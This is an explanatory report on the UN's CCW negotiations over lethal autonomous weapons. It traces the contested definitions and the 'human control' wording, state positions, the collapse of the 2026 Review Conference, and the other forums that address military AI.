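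States also argued over how to define the weapons. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal", pointing out that it was in the group's mandate and title. The word could matter in practice because a government might argue that a weapon built to destroy radars is not lethal, even if it kills their operators.

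In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how that number grew to more than 70 within a year.

In March 2026, by contrast, the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. The difference between the terms matters most when jamming cuts the link to a weapon such as the wingman.

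### What the September 2026 report requires

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. On Thursday, In den Bosch circulated a new draft and explained the changes, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He took the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening. On Friday he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the delegates finished early on Saturday morning.

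They settled on the phrase "control and human judgment". The American and Turkish delegates used it when describing the text, and the chair called such control and judgment a requirement for complying with the law of armed conflict. The word order probably matters, because the United States had refused "human control" in March and the new phrase attaches "human" directly only to "judgment". Other states read it more broadly. The French delegate told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report reaffirmed human control over autonomous systems, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

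The phrase would require less of a weapon with a human on the loop than it seems to. People would have to be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and to use it lawfully. A supervisor with a stop button is one way to provide control, but Italy's delegate described control and judgment as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", which could include limits set before launch. Delegates said nothing about the text that suggests a minimum veto window. The crew of a Phalanx could comply by choosing carefully when to switch it on, and the commander in the valley might comply without any supervisor.

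Türkiye gave a similar interpretation a few hours before the report was complete. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase. This is one government's interpretation, but nobody took the floor to dispute it.

The chair also recorded the group's stricter understanding of its definition, which classifies a weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would therefore fall under the definition even if its owner promised always to keep a human in the loop. This avoids having to determine which mode a force is using, which an outsider cannot tell from the hardware.

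The definition excludes a weapon if people have determined the "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but includes it if they specify only a category and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so it is similarly hard to apply when a formation of tanks scatters before the drones arrive.

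Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what the report lost in the final week, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to:

- the design and development of the weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Panama regretted that practical guidance on applying human judgment and control had also been removed. The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 likewise reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control had been removed.

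The group did not settle when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. This gap drew less attention than others, but it may matter most for armed forces that update their software every few weeks. France named legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects still missing, along with limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission. The American delegate agreed that the group had run out of time to settle the review question.

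*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises a fair question in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?" France and Türkiye accepted the same sentences within hours of each other but drew different duties from them.

### Prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest

The report follows a two-tier approach, which the Swiss delegate described as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. A state may never use a weapon that it cannot use within the law of war, for example because nobody can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. It may use other autonomous weapons, subject to conditions.

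The two-tier approach lets states regulate the Phalanx without banning it. Its weakness is that the upper tier, as the experts framed it, mostly prohibits what is already illegal, such as indiscriminate weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the tiers to go further than existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the rest to targeting objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. Earlier versions of the rolling text had included the second proposal. The table applies both approaches to some examples.

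| Weapon | Two tiers based on existing law | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed with restrictions | Allowed with restrictions |
| Munition that searches a valley for rocket launchers | Allowed if the commander can anticipate and limit its effects | The same |
| Munition that searches for civilian trucks carrying ammunition | Allowed on the same condition | Prohibited, because the trucks are military only while in use |
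| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers | Allowed on the same condition | Prohibited |
| Weapon whose effects nobody can predict | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carried troops in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. But the restriction would exclude many useful targets. The supply trucks that Ukraine's Hornets reportedly target, for example, could be ordinary lorries, whether or not the army has painted them green.

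The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting those who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police will use such weapons and that armed groups will acquire them. These concerns do not depend on how well the software recognises soldiers. For example, a drone could identify a uniform perfectly and still fail to detect that the person wearing it had surrendered.

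### Who wants what

Governments disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama think it isn't and led the push for a binding protocol. The case for new rules, as In den Bosch summarised it to Reuters in March, is that the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, which may leave a gap in accountability (via ThePrint). Austria also stresses timing. Its disarmament director, Kmentt (2025), wrote in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that he expected the weapons to become cheaper and spread across conflicts worldwide.

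Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. By the end of the September session, the count was 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 parties make up 55 percent of the convention's membership, enough to win most votes but not to reach consensus.

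The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also fears that a fixed standard would restrict it against enemies who face no such limits. A treaty that bound everyone would address the second concern only if someone could verify compliance, which is difficult when changing a line of code can turn a system that needs human approval into one that acts unless a human vetoes it. In September the US delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

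Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war, and it wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. It also called the CCW the best platform and other forums counterproductive, presumably in part because it has a veto in the CCW.

India wants the group to keep deliberating, with enough time and without "stigmatization" of new technology. It opposes parallel talks elsewhere that might produce a second set of rules. China's delegate said only that China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mutually acceptable mandate. This position is more favorable to regulation than Russia's, but the ban China has proposed would cover very few weapons.

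European states mostly support rules but differ on how binding they should be. On 22 October, 50 states including Ireland, Italy, France and Germany called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). They wanted three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Four weeks later, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Switzerland had said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

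Reports differ on Britain's position. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel. Other accounts of the November outcome name only the United States and Russia. Britain did not join the 50 states. In its September statement, it welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". The British delegate neither asked for treaty negotiations nor ruled them out. It seems fair to count Britain among the reluctant governments, but not among those that blocked the result.

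### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. The day before it opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers speak. Observers include the European Union, which cannot vote or veto.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the disruption came before the conference had reached any question about weapons. Delegates continued the talks by meeting informally, which excluded observers. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, which would have lasted until about 2031.

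Most delegations wanted to move much faster. A clear majority early in the week supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still stalling on Friday.

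Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account is useful even to readers who don't, because it records the wording at each stage.

| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
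| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate an instrument, by consensus |

By 2:00 the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, no argument in Geneva that night could have changed the result. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking rules gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

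Under the deal the presidency announced, the Group of Governmental Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and will report in 2028. The parties will decide only then whether the result should be a binding protocol or a document without legal force.

### How consensus sets the pace

Consensus in the CCW means that nobody objects. A state that dislikes a text can stay silent, and many do. The rule is still demanding with 128 parties. If each independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 percent. States do not decide independently, and in November the difficulty was a few determined opponents rather than scattered doubters. A single government without instructions to agree can block a text even if the other 127 support it.

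The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so Russia could hold up a discussion of weapons by disputing who may speak. It also governs how often the experts meet. They met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. At that rate, the 25 days that the Irish-led group wanted in 2027 would take two and a half years. The parties' shortened annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that monitors the talks.

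If developers release a new generation of models every six months, they will have produced about 28 generations between the first meeting in 2014 and the report in 2028. Even a binding protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took effect in July 1998. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in 2031.

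Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties agreed in 2003 to a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but it doesn't restrict any weapon. The ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus can work before a weapon spreads, but no major power badly wanted those lasers, and several want autonomous weapons.

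A government that expects to depend on autonomous weapons has reason to block a protocol it could simply decline to join, because treaties also affect states outside them. Allies may refuse to host a weapon they have banned, investors may avoid the companies that make it, and lawyers may eventually argue that the rule binds every state.

States have moved negotiations outside the CCW before. After a weak compromise on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they signed it 14 months later. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the arms trade treaty at a separate UN conference in March 2013, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week.

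Either route would be quicker for autonomous weapons, but neither would bind the countries that build most of them. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, yet it warned in September against moving the talks out of the convention, because it is the only forum where states with different security interests and technology work on one text. Japan and South Korea made similar points. Their argument weakened in November, when keeping every state in the talks required giving up the word "negotiate".

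### Progress or failure?

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the foreign ministry's statement beneath a much less positive news report. The Swiss can point out that the group now has a deadline, a text that all 128 parties accepted in September, and the task of producing an instrument rather than a list of elements for one.

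The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, called it a "damp squib" and questioned whether the current framework was still viable.

Comparing the old mandate with the new one supports the critics more than the Swiss. In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". After three years and 30 days of formal meetings, they have made a small advance by asking for the instrument itself, but they still have not settled its nature, the question that most divides them.

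Whether the mandate says "elaborate" or "negotiate" matters less than the reaction suggests. In 2009 the General Assembly called a conference to "elaborate" the arms trade treaty, and the process led to a treaty. But the 2009 mandate specified a legally binding instrument, and the November mandate does not. Whether the next two years produce anything binding will depend mainly on Russian and American policy in 2028.

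### Votes in New York and summits elsewhere

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, and in October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest one in committee, though such resolutions are only recommendations. Far fewer states, 98, supported a binding instrument or were open to one in November, since a government can support further discussion without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

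António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. He also proposed a two-tier approach, in which the treaty would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, and regulate the others. A weapon with a human on the loop has oversight, so his ban would not cover it. He and the president of the ICRC renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. The experts are not due to report until 2028, so states will miss his deadline by at least two years.

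All of this concerns weapons that select and attack targets. Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people, so they mostly fall outside it, although they bear directly on how well human control works. One possible exception is headquarters software that picks targets and sends drones to attack them without human approval, which could count as part of a "functionally integrated" weapon under the CCW text. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

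Those wider discussions have produced only voluntary texts. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two General Assembly resolutions from 2025. One urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of AI in the military domain, which covers targeting software as well as weapons. The other deals with AI in the command of nuclear forces.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also cover decision support. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. China declined to endorse the text from Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, even though it was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according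 to BTW Media. Governments support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their enemies ignore the rules. The description fits rules that slow a force down, such as human approval for each target, but it fits testing and training poorly, because an army that tests its air defence software protects its own pilots whatever the enemy does.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train people to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

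| Forum | Latest result | Legal force | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 | Undecided | Mostly not |
| General Assembly, on autonomous weapons | 163 votes in committee, October 2026 | None | Mostly not |
| General Assembly, on military AI | Resolutions in 2025, opposed by the United States and Russia | None | Yes |
| REAIM summits | A 2026 text without the United States or China | None | Yes |
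| Political Declaration | Endorsed by dozens of states since 2023 | None | Yes |

The only forum that might produce binding rules therefore leaves out most of the software used to choose targets in Gaza and Iran. The Political Declaration addresses the right problem for those wars but relies on each government to carry it out. The United States wrote it, and if CNN's sources are right, senior American officials still ignored their own software's warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.
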